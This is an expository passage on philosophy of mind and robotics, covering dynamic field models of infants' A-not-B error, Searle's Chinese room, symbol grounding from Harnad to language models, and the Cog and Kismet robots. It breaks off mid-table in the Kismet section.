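- the cue, a strong but brief input at the place where the adult has just hidden the toy
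- the memory of past reaches, which grows at A each time the infant reaches there

The last term, g(u), is the interaction between points in the field. Only points with activation above a threshold affect others, exciting close neighbours and inhibiting points further away. This lets a peak sustain itself and suppress other peaks. A field is in effect a long row of Beer's neurons, where the connection between any two depends only on the distance between them.

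### Why three seconds matter

A version of the model with two points, A and B, and invented numbers shows how the error arises. Let τ be one second, the input from the layout be 1 at each place, the activation at a cued place be 4 just after the cue, and the threshold for interaction be 5.

On the first trial, the adult hides the toy at A. Activation there decays from 4 toward 1, but after three seconds it is still slightly higher than at B. The adult then pushes the box of lids within reach, which strongly raises activation by the same amount across the field. The higher point crosses the threshold first and suppresses the other, so the infant reaches to A. If the memory input at A has grown to 1 after several such reaches, A's resting activation is 2.

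Now the adult hides the toy at B. The middle columns of the table show what happens in a young infant.

| Time since the cue | A, younger | B, younger | A, older | B, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 second | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 3 seconds | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

An infant allowed to reach immediately reaches for B. After a one-second delay, the tendencies to reach for A and B are nearly equal, and random fluctuations could decide between them. After three seconds, the tendency to reach for A is stronger, because the effect of the cue has faded but the memory of past reaches has not.

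In an older infant, the interaction begins at a lower threshold. The last two columns assume a threshold of 3 instead of 5, and that a point above it adds 4 to its own input and subtracts 2 from the other's. The cue now raises B above the threshold, so B settles at 5 instead of fading, while A falls toward zero. The older infant still has the habit of reaching to A, but the memory of the cue outlasts the delay.

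### Making the error come and go

If this is right, the error should not require a hidden toy. *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* (Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues, 2009) describes a version in which two identical objects stay in plain view. The experimenter picks one up and waves it, and three seconds later the infant is allowed to reach. After six trials at A, about 80 per cent of infants aged eight to ten months typically still reach to A when the experimenter waves the object at B. Longo and Bertenthal (2006) list similar errors with transparent covers and with uncovered toys. A failure to believe in hidden objects cannot explain errors with visible ones, although it could still add to the difficulty when the toy is hidden.

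Clearfield and colleagues also ran the model 300 times at each of many cue strengths. Without a delay, errors became steadily rarer as the cue grew stronger. With a three-second delay, they stayed common over most of the range, then dropped suddenly once the cue was strong enough to trigger the interaction. Infants, too, made fewer errors without a delay and needed a more striking cue to reach correctly after three seconds. Almost any theory that includes a fading memory would predict these infant results, so the sudden drop is the model's more distinctive prediction.

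The most surprising tests changed the infant's posture or the weight of its arms. In *Knowing in the context of acting* (Smith, Thelen and colleagues, 1999), ten-month-olds sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial, and they then searched correctly. Linda Smith's explanation is that a memory of reaching specifies how to move the arm from a particular starting position, so it has little influence once that position changes. Her later review, *Cognition as a dynamic system* (2005), reports the same effect at eight months, and reports that other kinds of distraction did not produce it. It also describes an experiment with wrist weights, in which infants who reached with heavy arms on the A trials and light ones on the B trial, or the reverse, did as well as infants two or three months older. The review does not give the number of infants in either experiment.

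Lew, Hopkins and colleagues (2007), in *Postural change effects on infants' AB task performance*, found that standing infants up helps only when it changes the position of the hiding places relative to the hand. When they raised the table along with the infant, keeping that position the same, the infants did poorly. The habit therefore seems to lie in planning where the hand must go, not in the muscle forces that carry out the reach. This supports a field of reach directions, but it makes the effect of the wrist weights puzzling, since a heavier arm needs more force but the hiding places stay where they were.

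Weights may help for some other reason. Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017), in *Integration of Thought and Action*, tested 35 children aged 24 months on a different task, in which the toy moves out of sight before the child searches. Weights did not help immediately, but the children who wore them did better than chance after a first attempt. They wore the weights throughout the task, so no change in weight separated a new reach from an old habit. Perhaps a heavy arm makes a child slower to commit to a movement.

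### Diamond's objections

Adele Diamond, a developmental neuroscientist, thought that Thelen and Smith had studied a different task. In *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, Diamond points out that they used lids that blended into the background and set them 12.5 centimetres apart, less than half the usual distance. They gave infants six trials at A after four training trials, whereas most researchers give one or two in all. They also moved on to B even if the infant had reached wrongly on the last A trial, which makes it hard to say that the infant was repeating an established response.

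Some of Diamond's evidence counts directly against the model. In the model, repeated reaching builds up the habit, yet infants make the error as often after one reach to A as after three. The model also predicts that infants will reach at random after many switches between A and B, and they do not. When Diamond tested the same infants every two weeks for six months, the error never went away, but it took longer delays to produce as they grew older. This last result rules out the simplified example, in which memory lasts indefinitely once the infant is old enough, but a peak that decays more slowly with age would fit.

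Diamond also found that infants made the error when they had only watched the experimenter retrieve the toy at A. This seems to rule out an explanation based on the infant's own reaching, unless watching also leaves a trace in the infant's motor planning. Longo and Bertenthal's results suggest that it may, at least when the infant could easily copy the action. They found that watching produced the error only if the experimenter used the hand on the same side as the toy. If the experimenter reached across, the infants searched at random.

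Diamond argues instead that success requires working memory, to keep the hiding place in mind, and inhibition, to hold back a response that has worked before. Both depend on the prefrontal cortex, and monkeys with damage to part of it fail under much the same conditions as infants. She notes that these two abilities correspond closely to quantities in the model, namely the activation left by the cue and the pull of past reaches that it has to overcome. The two sides agree about most of the components but disagree about whether the memory belongs to the planning of movement or to something more general.

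Good simulations cannot settle that. Clearfield and Diedrich (2006) point out that a connectionist model by Yuko Munakata shares one of the field model's less obvious predictions, that very young infants should reach correctly before they begin to make the error. In both models, weak activation leaves little lasting trace, so there is no strong habit to repeat. Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, questioned how embodied the field model is. The equation doesn't represent the arm or posture, so to reproduce the effect of standing up, a modeller has to decide that standing weakens the memory input and reduce that input accordingly.

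### The same fields in robots

Schöner had been using this kind of mathematics on robots since the 1990s. His group's vehicles steered by an equation for heading much like the one Fajen and colleagues later fitted to people. The equation works while the target is in view, but if something blocks the view, the robot has nothing to steer by.

A field solves this problem because a peak can outlast its input. In a 1995 paper, Christoph Engels and Schöner argued that dynamic fields could give behaviour-based robots representations, which Brooks had said simple robots were better without. Estela Bicho, Pierre Mallet and Schöner later used a field to steer a small vehicle toward sounds. The field merged the signals from several microphones into one peak, settled on one source when there were two, and kept the direction for a while after the sound stopped. The peak feeds directly into the equation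 that controls the wheels, without a list of objects or a planner.

Schöner's group also ran the A-not-B model on a robot, with the model continuously linked to the robot's sensors and motors. The experimenter cued A for six trials, and the robot usually turned toward it. When the experimenter then cued B, the robot could still turn to A after the delay. This shows that the equation is enough to produce the error in a physical machine, but it is much weaker evidence that infants make the error for the same reason.

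More recent systems link many fields together. In 2019 Jan Tekülve, Schöner and others described a robot that learned an order of colours from a person who showed it coloured objects one at a time. When it saw the same colours in a new arrangement, it looked from object to object, stored where each one was, and pointed to them in the order it had learned. If someone moved an object, the robot updated its memory of the scene. Each step was a stable peak that became unstable when the step was complete and gave way to the next, without a program counter. Tekülve and Schöner later built a simulated agent that learned from its own experience what they call beliefs.

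### Whether a peak is a belief

An observer might say that an infant who reaches to A believes the toy is there. Dynamic field theory attributes the reach to a peak of activation instead. Whether this eliminates the belief or only explains it depends on what the peak represents.

The peak at A is better read as standing for the direction of the coming reach than for the toy's location, because the field is defined over directions of reaching and the same peak forms when there is no hidden toy. A peak that stood for the toy's location would be false, but one that stands for the direction of a reach is neither true nor false, even when the reach fails to get the toy. That makes the peak more like an intention than a belief, so "she believes the toy is at A" is probably the wrong description of the infant. She still has intentionality on this account, because an intention is also about something.

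Smith makes the bolder claim that a plan to reach to B, if it lasts through the delay, in itself implements a "belief" that objects persist. The plan functions partly like such a belief, since it directs the infant to a hidden toy. But when the experimenter only waves an object and leaves it in view, the infant must sustain the same plan even though nothing is hidden. So the plan alone can't distinguish an infant who believes in hidden objects from one who doesn't.

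Studies of looking suggest that infants have some such knowledge well before they can reach for a hidden toy. These studies rely on the finding that infants look longer at events they do not expect. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, a screen swung backward and appeared to pass through a box hidden behind it. Infants a few months old looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped at the box. *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) reports that infants seem sensitive to hidden objects at three and a half months but do not retrieve them until eight months.

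Longer looking is an uncertain sign of knowledge. The psychologist Nora Newcombe found that most children cannot accurately predict how an object will rotate until they are about four and a half. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Infant Cognition*, she says that much of cognitive development needs rethinking because of doubts about what looking time shows. A young infant may detect that something is odd without having a state that the infant could use to find the toy.

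Smith replies that no result could disprove the existence of an object concept that need not show itself in behaviour. This is a fair objection to a concept that is used to explain away every failure and predicts nothing, but it is less fair to Diamond, who reports that infants occasionally look at B while reaching to A. She compares this to dialling a friend's old phone number while reminding oneself of the new one, which is much like Clark's example of a child who knows that she is moving the wrong way. Diamond says infants rarely do this, but even a few cases suggest that looking and reaching can draw on different states.

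Dynamic field theory can allow for this with two fields, one for where the toy is and one for where to reach. A peak could persist at B in the first field while habit produces a peak at A in the second. The peak at B would be a much better candidate for a belief, because it would be about the toy, it would be wrong if somebody had secretly moved the toy, and it could guide looking as well as reaching. This model draws the distinction between knowing and doing that Smith wanted to avoid, and it needs no symbols.

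Smith describes experiments in which toddlers use memory for a place to learn a word. A child of one and a half to two years plays with one object on her left and another on her right. After both are gone, the experimenter directs her attention to one side of the bare table and says a new word, such as "dax". The child takes the word as the name of the object that had been there. A remembered direction can thus do much more than guide a reach, since it lets her connect a word with something absent. Smith cites ongoing research in which a change of posture disrupts this word learning, as it does the A-not-B error.

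Schöner himself keeps representation. In *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, Schöner (2019) argues that attractor states represent mental states. The eyes jump about three times a second, yet what we see does not seem to jump with them, and most thinking goes on without any stimulus. So the brain must have patterns of activity that survive changes in input, and a self-sustaining peak is such a pattern. He places these peaks in whole populations of neurons and cites experiments in which disturbing a population's activity changed an animal's behaviour, which is evidence that the activity is a cause of the behaviour and not only a sign of it.

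A stable state is not necessarily a representation, however, since the arms of a governor also settle into one. A peak that outlasts the cue differs because it carries information that the sensors no longer supply, which is what Marstaller and colleagues measured. The sound-seeking vehicle has such a peak. The peak stands for the direction of a source that has gone quiet, steers the wheels, and is wrong if the source has moved. It is therefore a representation by the same standard as Toto's map, though it has only one use. The robot that points at colours is closer to having beliefs, because it can use its memory of where the red object is to point in a different order later, and that memory changes when someone moves the object.

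A functionalist could count the infant's state as a belief and the robot's as a very minimal one, since the infant's state is probably connected to far more things, including hunger, the adult's face and soon words. Schöner's argument about vision gives no reason to credit the robot with experience too. He infers stable brain activity from the steadiness of human experience, and the equation does not support the reverse inference, from a stable peak to an experience.

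## The Chinese room inside a robot: whether a body gives states meaning

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to make a machine's states be about anything. The robot that points at coloured objects runs on a program, and it keeps a record of where each object is. If Searle was right, this record, which we naturally describe as being about the objects, may be about them only for the people watching. He made his argument before Brooks built his robots, and he had already replied to the objection that a body would give a program's states meaning.

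### The argument in steps

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used as his example a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although that is not in the story. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to using programs as tools for studying the mind.

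He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rulebook in English for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in sheets of writing, and he follows the rules and passes other sheets back. Unknown to him, the incoming sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the outgoing ones contain answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

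1. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their shapes.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow any such rules by hand, including those of a program that answers questions in Chinese perfectly.
3. That person would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
5. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding or for any other state with intentionality.

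Searle adds the premise that brain processes produce intentionality, which he regards as an empirical fact. It follows that they don't produce it just by running a program, and that any machine with intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, disputes step 4. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

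This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand Chinese unless the person does. That general principle is doubtful, since a person's immune system can distinguish between viruses that she cannot tell apart. But the systems reply still needs a positive reason to think that the memorised program understands, and the only reason given is that it produces good answers. Searle points out that one can also describe a stomach as processing information, yet nobody concludes that it understands anything.

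### Putting the room in a robot

The robot reply came from Yale. Its supporters proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat. The robot's symbol for a hamburger would then be connected to hamburgers, unlike the symbol in Schank's program.

Searle first notes that this reply gives up strong AI, because it admits that thinking takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him come from the camera, and some that he passes out work the motors. He knows neither fact and is still only matching symbols by their shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

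A defender of the robot reply can accept that a program alone is not enough, and deny only that a robot is in the same position as the man. The robot has causal links with hamburgers whether or not the man knows about them. A nerve cell behind the eye doesn't know where its signals come from either, yet it plays a part in seeing. The man's ignorance shows that *he* learns nothing about hamburgers from the camera. To conclude that the robot has no states about hamburgers, Searle again has to assume that the robot can't understand anything the man inside it doesn't.

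Müller suggests that Brooks's robots avoid the scenario because they have no central agent for Searle to replace. This doesn't help much, since one man could work through all of Allen's modules in turn.

Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, we couldn't resist attributing intentionality to it if we knew nothing more about it. He says we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We attribute mental states to dogs and apes, he says, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. The robot Toto fails this test, since Mataric's description of its program explains its behaviour. But neuroscientists may one day explain everything a dog does by its nerve cells, and the dog would not lose its beliefs. Searle would have to say that the dog still has beliefs because its nerve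 cells have the right causal powers, so his judgement of the robot rests on that claim more than on our ability to explain what it does.

### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion about symbols but thought a machine could overcome the difficulty. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the meanings of a machine's symbols could belong to the machine instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads to more unknown characters. People who decipher ancient scripts sometimes succeed at a similar task, but they already have a language and know a good deal about the world. Someone with no first language would keep looking up definitions without ever learning what any of the words meant.

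Harnad also rejected the idea that a symbol system only needs somebody to plug in a camera. The hard part is picking out the things that the symbols refer to. (Shakey could do this for boxes because its designers had painted them and kept everything else out of the room.) His own proposal, which he explained with horses, has three stages:

- An *iconic representation* is an inner copy of the shape that a horse casts on the eye. By comparing copies, the system can judge how alike two views are.
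- A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things one might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the correct name.
- Names for such categories serve as the basic symbols, and the system can combine them. If it has learned to recognise horses and stripes, it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and then recognise the first zebra it sees.

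On this account only some words need a direct connection with the senses, and the rest inherit their grounding through descriptions. But Harnad denied that the earlier stages mean anything on their own. An inner copy of a horse's shape no more means a horse than a camera's image does. He thought the interpretation of a system's symbols would belong to the system itself only if the symbols could combine systematically and the system could discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. Toto could learn to recognise a particular corridor, but it falls well short of this standard because it could not use the category "corridor" in a description. Harnad admitted that even a system that passed every such test might lack subjective meaning.

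Harnad's proposal answers Searle only in part. An inner copy of a shape is a physical trace and not a symbol, so a man with a rulebook could not do that part of the work. But engineers usually run neural networks as programs on digital computers, and the man could do all those calculations by hand. Harnad acknowledged in a footnote that if such a simulation can do everything a real network can, a network is only a special kind of symbolic model.

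### Brooks: grounding representations or giving them up

In the same year, Brooks proposed the *physical grounding hypothesis*, that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. In practice, a robot must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, rather than relying on typed input and output.

Brooks's reason for wanting physical grounding was practical. He expected symbols without a carefully built grounding to fit a robot's sensors and motors badly. For example, a planner for the monkey and bananas puzzle needs a description that mentions boxes, bananas and what is above what, but that description doesn't help a robot decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks was asking whether a robot's inner states suit its body and its task, while Harnad was asking whether they mean anything to the robot.

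Brooks then added that once a designer accepts the hypothesis, "the need for traditional symbolic representations soon fades entirely". Müller asks which of the two he wants, grounded representations or none. He considers three readings:

- Brooks's robots have grounded representations. Brooks himself appears to deny this.
- The robots have no representations of their own but could provide the grounding for a symbolic system built on top. Müller cites an argument by Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo that such robots can learn to recognise only individual things. That is at best like learning a proper name, and does not give them a general term such as "box".
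- The robots have no representations, and intelligent behaviour does not need any.

Müller settles on the last reading and finds it "strangely unmotivated". If classical AI fails because its symbols represent nothing to the machine, replacing it with robots whose states also represent nothing is odd.

The 1990 paper does contain this tension, but it can be read as making a milder claim, that a robot will need few representations and that any it has must be grounded. This reading fits what Brooks wrote a year later about partial models, and it fits Toto, whose map came from its own sonars and compass. It does not answer Searle, because Toto's map is also part of a program. Toto has the connection with the world that Schank's program lacked, but this reading does not explain why such a connection should amount to meaning.

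### What a state is for

A causal connection alone doesn't give a state meaning, as smoke and the wet rock show. Because a representation can be false, something has to determine what a state is *supposed* to indicate. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan propose that the state's function does this. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating something and still be wrong.

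Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution selected these cells because their activity went together with real edges. When one fires and there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Four other cases show how much depends on where a function comes from:

| State | Can it be wrong? | Whose purposes fix its function? |
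|---|---|---|
| Wetness of the rock at the Australian club | Not by itself, but it can mislead people who rely on the sign | The people who put up the sign and those who use it |
| Reading of a thermometer | Yes, for example if the scale has slipped | The maker's and the users' |
| Activity of a frog's fly detector | Yes, if it responds to something that is not a fly | Nobody's, since natural selection gave it its function |
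| Allen's sonar reading | Yes, if the sound bounces off several walls | Brooks's |

The rock and the thermometer are representations *for* people. Müller makes the same point about the metal strip that bends with temperature inside a thermostat, which would seemingly lose its function if somebody used it for something else. Theories like Dretske's cannot use such functions to explain minds, because the functions depend on people's purposes, which are among the mental states the theories are meant to explain. By this standard, Allen's sonar reading gets its function from people, as the thermometer's reading does. Brooks used it to keep the robot away from walls, but another engineer could have used it to keep the robot close to them.

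The frog's detector does not have this problem, but it is harder to say what it represents. Suppose the frog snaps at a small dark pellet thrown past it. The detector is wrong if its function is to indicate flies, but right if its function is to indicate small dark moving things. Nearly all the small dark moving things in the frog's pond were flies, so it is unclear that natural selection favoured one function over the other. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The evolved agent that fled from a wide circle raised the same problem, since its state might have stood for "diamond" or for "wide".

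An engineer's intention can settle what counts as a mistake where evolution does not. Brooks describes a program that made a robot follow moving objects by sight. It chased a black trash can on a string, a drinking mug and a pink plastic flamingo. The designers wanted it to follow anything that moved, so chasing the flamingo was not a mistake. We know this only because we can consult the designers, and their purpose is what makes it true.

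Agents like Beer's come somewhere between the frog and Allen. Nobody chose what any neuron in them should indicate, and the connections survived because networks that had them scored better. The experimenter wrote the scoring rule, but that alone need not make the agent's states meaningful only to the experimenter. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, and a dog still sees the sheep for itself. The comparison is limited, because dogs had eyes and appetites before anyone bred them, whereas Beer's agent has only its score. The falling circles were also simulated. The agent's simulated sensors responded to numbers in the same computer, so at most its states had the function of tracking those numbers. If the selection took place on a physical robot, the states could acquire the function of tracking walls and people.

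Explaining content by history has an awkward consequence. If an engineer types random connection strengths into a second robot and happens to hit on exactly those of the evolved one, the two robots will behave identically, but on this account only the evolved robot's states will have content of their own. A functionalist who cares about what a state does now would treat the two alike. A supporter of the historical account can reply that nothing in the second robot is *supposed* to do anything yet, so nothing in it can go wrong. This reply seems right on the day the robot is switched on, but less so after it has spent years finding its way around an office.

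### Whether a dynamical system escapes the argument

Searle aimed his argument at machines whose operation is defined as "computational processes over formally defined elements". Watt's governor is not such a machine. A man with a rulebook could calculate where its arms will go, but his calculations would not steady an engine unless something used them to move a valve. Step 1 is therefore false of a governor, so the argument does not apply to it. Searle accepts this limit. When people predicted that engineers would build devices with whatever causal processes matter, he replied that he had no objection, except that they had given up the claim he was attacking.

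However, a system's states may lack meaning even if Searle's argument doesn't apply to them. A river and its banks are coupled, because the current cuts the banks and the banks steer the current, yet neither is about the other. Searle discusses the thermostat, which is coupled to a room's temperature much as the governor is to an engine. John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that any theory with this result is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He admitted that he gave no argument for this. But he also observed that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and it is hard to see what these differences would be in a thermostat or a governor.

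Most of the agents that dynamicists build run on digital computers, and Searle's argument applies to those directly. For the self-exciting neuron in the account of Beer's networks, the equation gives a rate of change of about −0.85 when the activation is 3. With a time step of 0.1, the man in the room would write down 2.915 as the next activation. He could work through a whole trial this way without learning that the numbers concerned a falling diamond.

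Searle thought it was plainly a mistake to confuse a simulation with the real thing, since nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But some simulations do what the original does. A simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums, and an electronic governor can steady a real engine. The comparison with rain supports Searle only if meaning is like wetness, which is disputed.

Searle's water-pipe example raises a further problem for dynamicists. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in an enormous network of pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Although the pipes are a physical system with real pressures and flows, Searle thinks it absurd to say that they understand Chinese, either alone or together with the man, because they reproduce the formal pattern of the brain's activity without its causal powers. An equation also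 describes a pattern that different materials can share, and Johnson and colleagues showed that masses and springs can perform the function of Beer's neurons. Dynamicists who hold that the right equations are enough for meaning in any material are therefore open to Searle's objection, while those who hold that the material matters come close to his own view.

That view allows for thinking machines. Searle says that human beings are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. A different chemistry might also produce thought, as it might in Martians. He compares intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular physical processes, and treats the question of which processes can produce it as empirical. The weakness of this position is that he does not identify the relevant powers or offer a test for them, so it gives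 no way to tell whether a given robot has them.

### Language models and the octopus

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in vast amounts of text. One that trains only on text is in much the same position as Searle's man, since it receives and produces only writing. It works with vectors, long lists of numbers that reflect how words occur together. When Harnad wrote in 1990 that he thought neural networks were free of the grounding problem, he had in mind networks that learned from sensory images. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a network trained only on text seems to connect numbers only to other numbers, as a symbolic system connects symbols only to other symbols. They call this the vector grounding problem.

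Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean nothing to it. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, but they grant that good answers alone would not give the octopus's signals meaning.

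Coelho Mollo and Millière begin their defence of language models by separating five things that researchers call grounding. A word may be connected with the thing it refers to, with sensory and motor states, with other words, with what a partner in conversation means by it, or with entries in a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, gets beyond defining symbols by other symbols. They object to Harnad that linking the word "horse" to an inner image doesn't explain why the image is about horses. This is a little unfair, because Harnad had traced the connection back to real objects and to "a history of behavioral interactions with them", which are close to the two things they go on to require.

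The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a system's states to have meaning. The states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. In a summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a model trained on text could meet both. People who see dogs and live through rainstorms write about them, so text carries information about dogs and rain. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to quarks and ancient cities. The selection comes mainly from fine-tuning, further training in which developers reward answers that are helpful, harmless and accurate. If an inner state survives this training because it carries information that makes answers true, then carrying that information is its function.

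There is good evidence that text contains a surprising amount of information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work in which researchers recovered the rough coordinates of cities from language models' inner states. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their computer colour codes, and it then did well at producing codes for other colour words. These results show that the models' states share some of the structure of colours and places, but structure alone doesn't determine what the states are about. For example, the distances between cities fit a map and its mirror image equally well. The selection condition matters so much because something other than structure has to connect the states with this world.

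The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the same kind of theory to challenge that condition. It concludes that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. If the people who rate a model's answers believe, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, their ratings will favour states that lead to "Sydney", so the training selects for agreement with the raters. When the raters are right, the answers they agree with are also true, just as the small dark things in the frog's pond are also flies.

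This is a serious objection to grounding through ratings, but not all training depends on ratings. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, for example by running the code a model writes. If training preserves a state because the code works, it does so regardless of anyone's opinion of the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related suggestion about board games. A network that learns only to predict legal moves can develop states that track the positions of the pieces and affect its predictions. These cases are convincing for code and games, but they don't show that a model has states about dogs or rain.

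In a comment on the summary, Wojciech Kryszak raises another challenge to the theory. He notes that engineers also tune industrial controllers until they guide behaviour successfully, and asks where the difference lies. There is probably little difference in principle, and such a controller probably has a state with a very simple content. This is less of a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière than it would have been for McCarthy, because they do not claim that a system with grounded states has a mind, understands language or is conscious. They also warn that a model's states may be about features of the world that match no human concept.

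Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but like a language model, its only access to the world would be through records of other people's lives. Engineers could also attach an already trained language model to a robot to translate instructions into commands, but according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this would not by itself make the model's states refer to anything new. They see more promise in models trained on camera images, movements and the results of those movements, because such training can select states for helping the robot act successfully.

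Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks that this approach starts in the wrong place. In his view, organisms achieve grounding through "structured, concern-laden encounter with the world", and very simple minds do so without any representational content. Language coordinates with this connection but cannot create it. His view explains why the signals of an intelligent animal like the octopus seem empty when it has never encountered coconuts. It is less clear why a state must involve concern to be *about* something, as opposed to mattering to the creature that has it. If concern is necessary, cameras and wheels will not supply it, since Allen avoided walls for hours although nothing in its program made a collision bad for it.

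## Cog and Kismet: humanoid robots and the question of feeling

In the 1990s Brooks's group built two robots that were meant to have something like preferences. Cog, begun in 1993, had the head, arms and torso of an adult, and the group wanted it to learn from people as a small child does. Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a head with large eyes and movable ears, and named processes in its control system after needs and emotions. People who watched Brooks's earlier robot Allen avoid a wall had little reason to wonder whether it felt anything, but several people who scolded Kismet felt guilty about it.

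### From insects to a two-year-old

Bryson, who was a graduate student on Cog at the start, writes in *The attentional spotlight* (2006) that Brooks had planned to work up to human intelligence slowly, by building an insect, an iguana, a cat and then possibly a human. During a sabbatical in 1992, Brooks decided that he had only one more major fight left in him and skipped to the last step, though he aimed for a two-year-old. The philosopher Daniel Dennett joined the team. When Andy Clark objected that Brooks had always said to study simpler creatures first, Dennett replied in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (1994) that insect minds are not very interesting.

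In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) gave two better reasons. Parallel computers had become powerful enough to make the attempt plausible. They also took seriously George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that abstract thought is built on patterns of bodily movement, as when we "confront" a fact. To form such concepts, a machine would need a body like ours, so they planned strain gauges in the spine to register posture and heat sensors on the motors to register effort.

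Brooks and Stein expected Cog to come to respond to similar things in similar ways, without their writing symbols into it. They expected it later to produce the same responses without the stimulus, as people do when they imagine something. They also addressed the argument about Allen's messages. Suppose a wire carries a voltage whenever something red is visible. An observer may say that the voltage represents red, but they wrote that for the robot the voltage simply *is* the presence of something red. If so, the robot cannot treat the signal as mistaken, and the signal falls short of a strict standard for representation.

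Their timetable, which ran to September 1997, began with eye movements and went on to face recognition, a simple language, imagination and "multiple-drafts emergence". The last item refers to Dennett's theory of consciousness, in which the brain has no central place where experience comes together. Many processes produce and revise their own versions of events, and the conscious versions are those that go on to influence memory, speech and action.

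Bryson reports that the original funding proposal failed and that Cog never came close to testing Dennett's ideas. By 1999 Cog could follow a moving object with its eyes, point at a target, find faces and imitate a nod. It could also learn to move its eyes quickly to a target, and MIT News reported that it relearned this with the same program after the researchers gave it a new head. These are real achievements, but they belong to the early part of the timetable. Bryson thinks the task also strained the subsumption architecture, which gave each module almost no memory. A two-year-old is still forming categories, and so must store a lot of experience before being able to categorize it.

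### Kismet's drives and emotions

In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) describes three drives in Kismet: to engage with people, to engage with toys, and to rest now and then. Each is a quantity that grows if nothing satisfies it, as hunger does. A person who plays with Kismet at a comfortable distance brings the social drive back to a middle range, but coming too close or moving too much pushes it past that range to the opposite extreme.

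When Kismet is alone, the middle of the range is not an attractor for its social drive, and only "sleep" will bring the drive back there. While Kismet is awake, a person has to keep the drive there, and Kismet's face influences what the person does, so the two are coupled in the dynamicists' sense. People tend to bring out a toy when Kismet looks bored, and they back off when it looks distressed.

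The emotions work faster, over seconds. Small hand-written programs called releasers detect conditions such as a toy moving fast near the face. Each active releaser contributes three numbers between −1250 and 1250:

- *arousal*, from sleepy to excited
- *valence*, from unpleasant to pleasant
- *stance*, from withdrawing to approaching

Kismet's emotional state is a point in the space these axes define. Breazeal added the stance axis because anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so without it they would occupy almost the same region. Nine competing processes, such as joy, fear and boredom, each correspond to a region of the space, and the most active one wins.

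### A toy too close to the face

Suppose someone shakes a toy right in front of Kismet. The releaser for a threatening toy contributes 1200 for arousal, −1000 for valence and −1000 for stance. Each emotion process accepts only the numbers that suit it:

| Process | Arousal 1200 | Valence −1000 | Stance −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Anger | accepts | accepts | rejects |
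| Disgust | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Sorrow | rejects | accepts | accepts |
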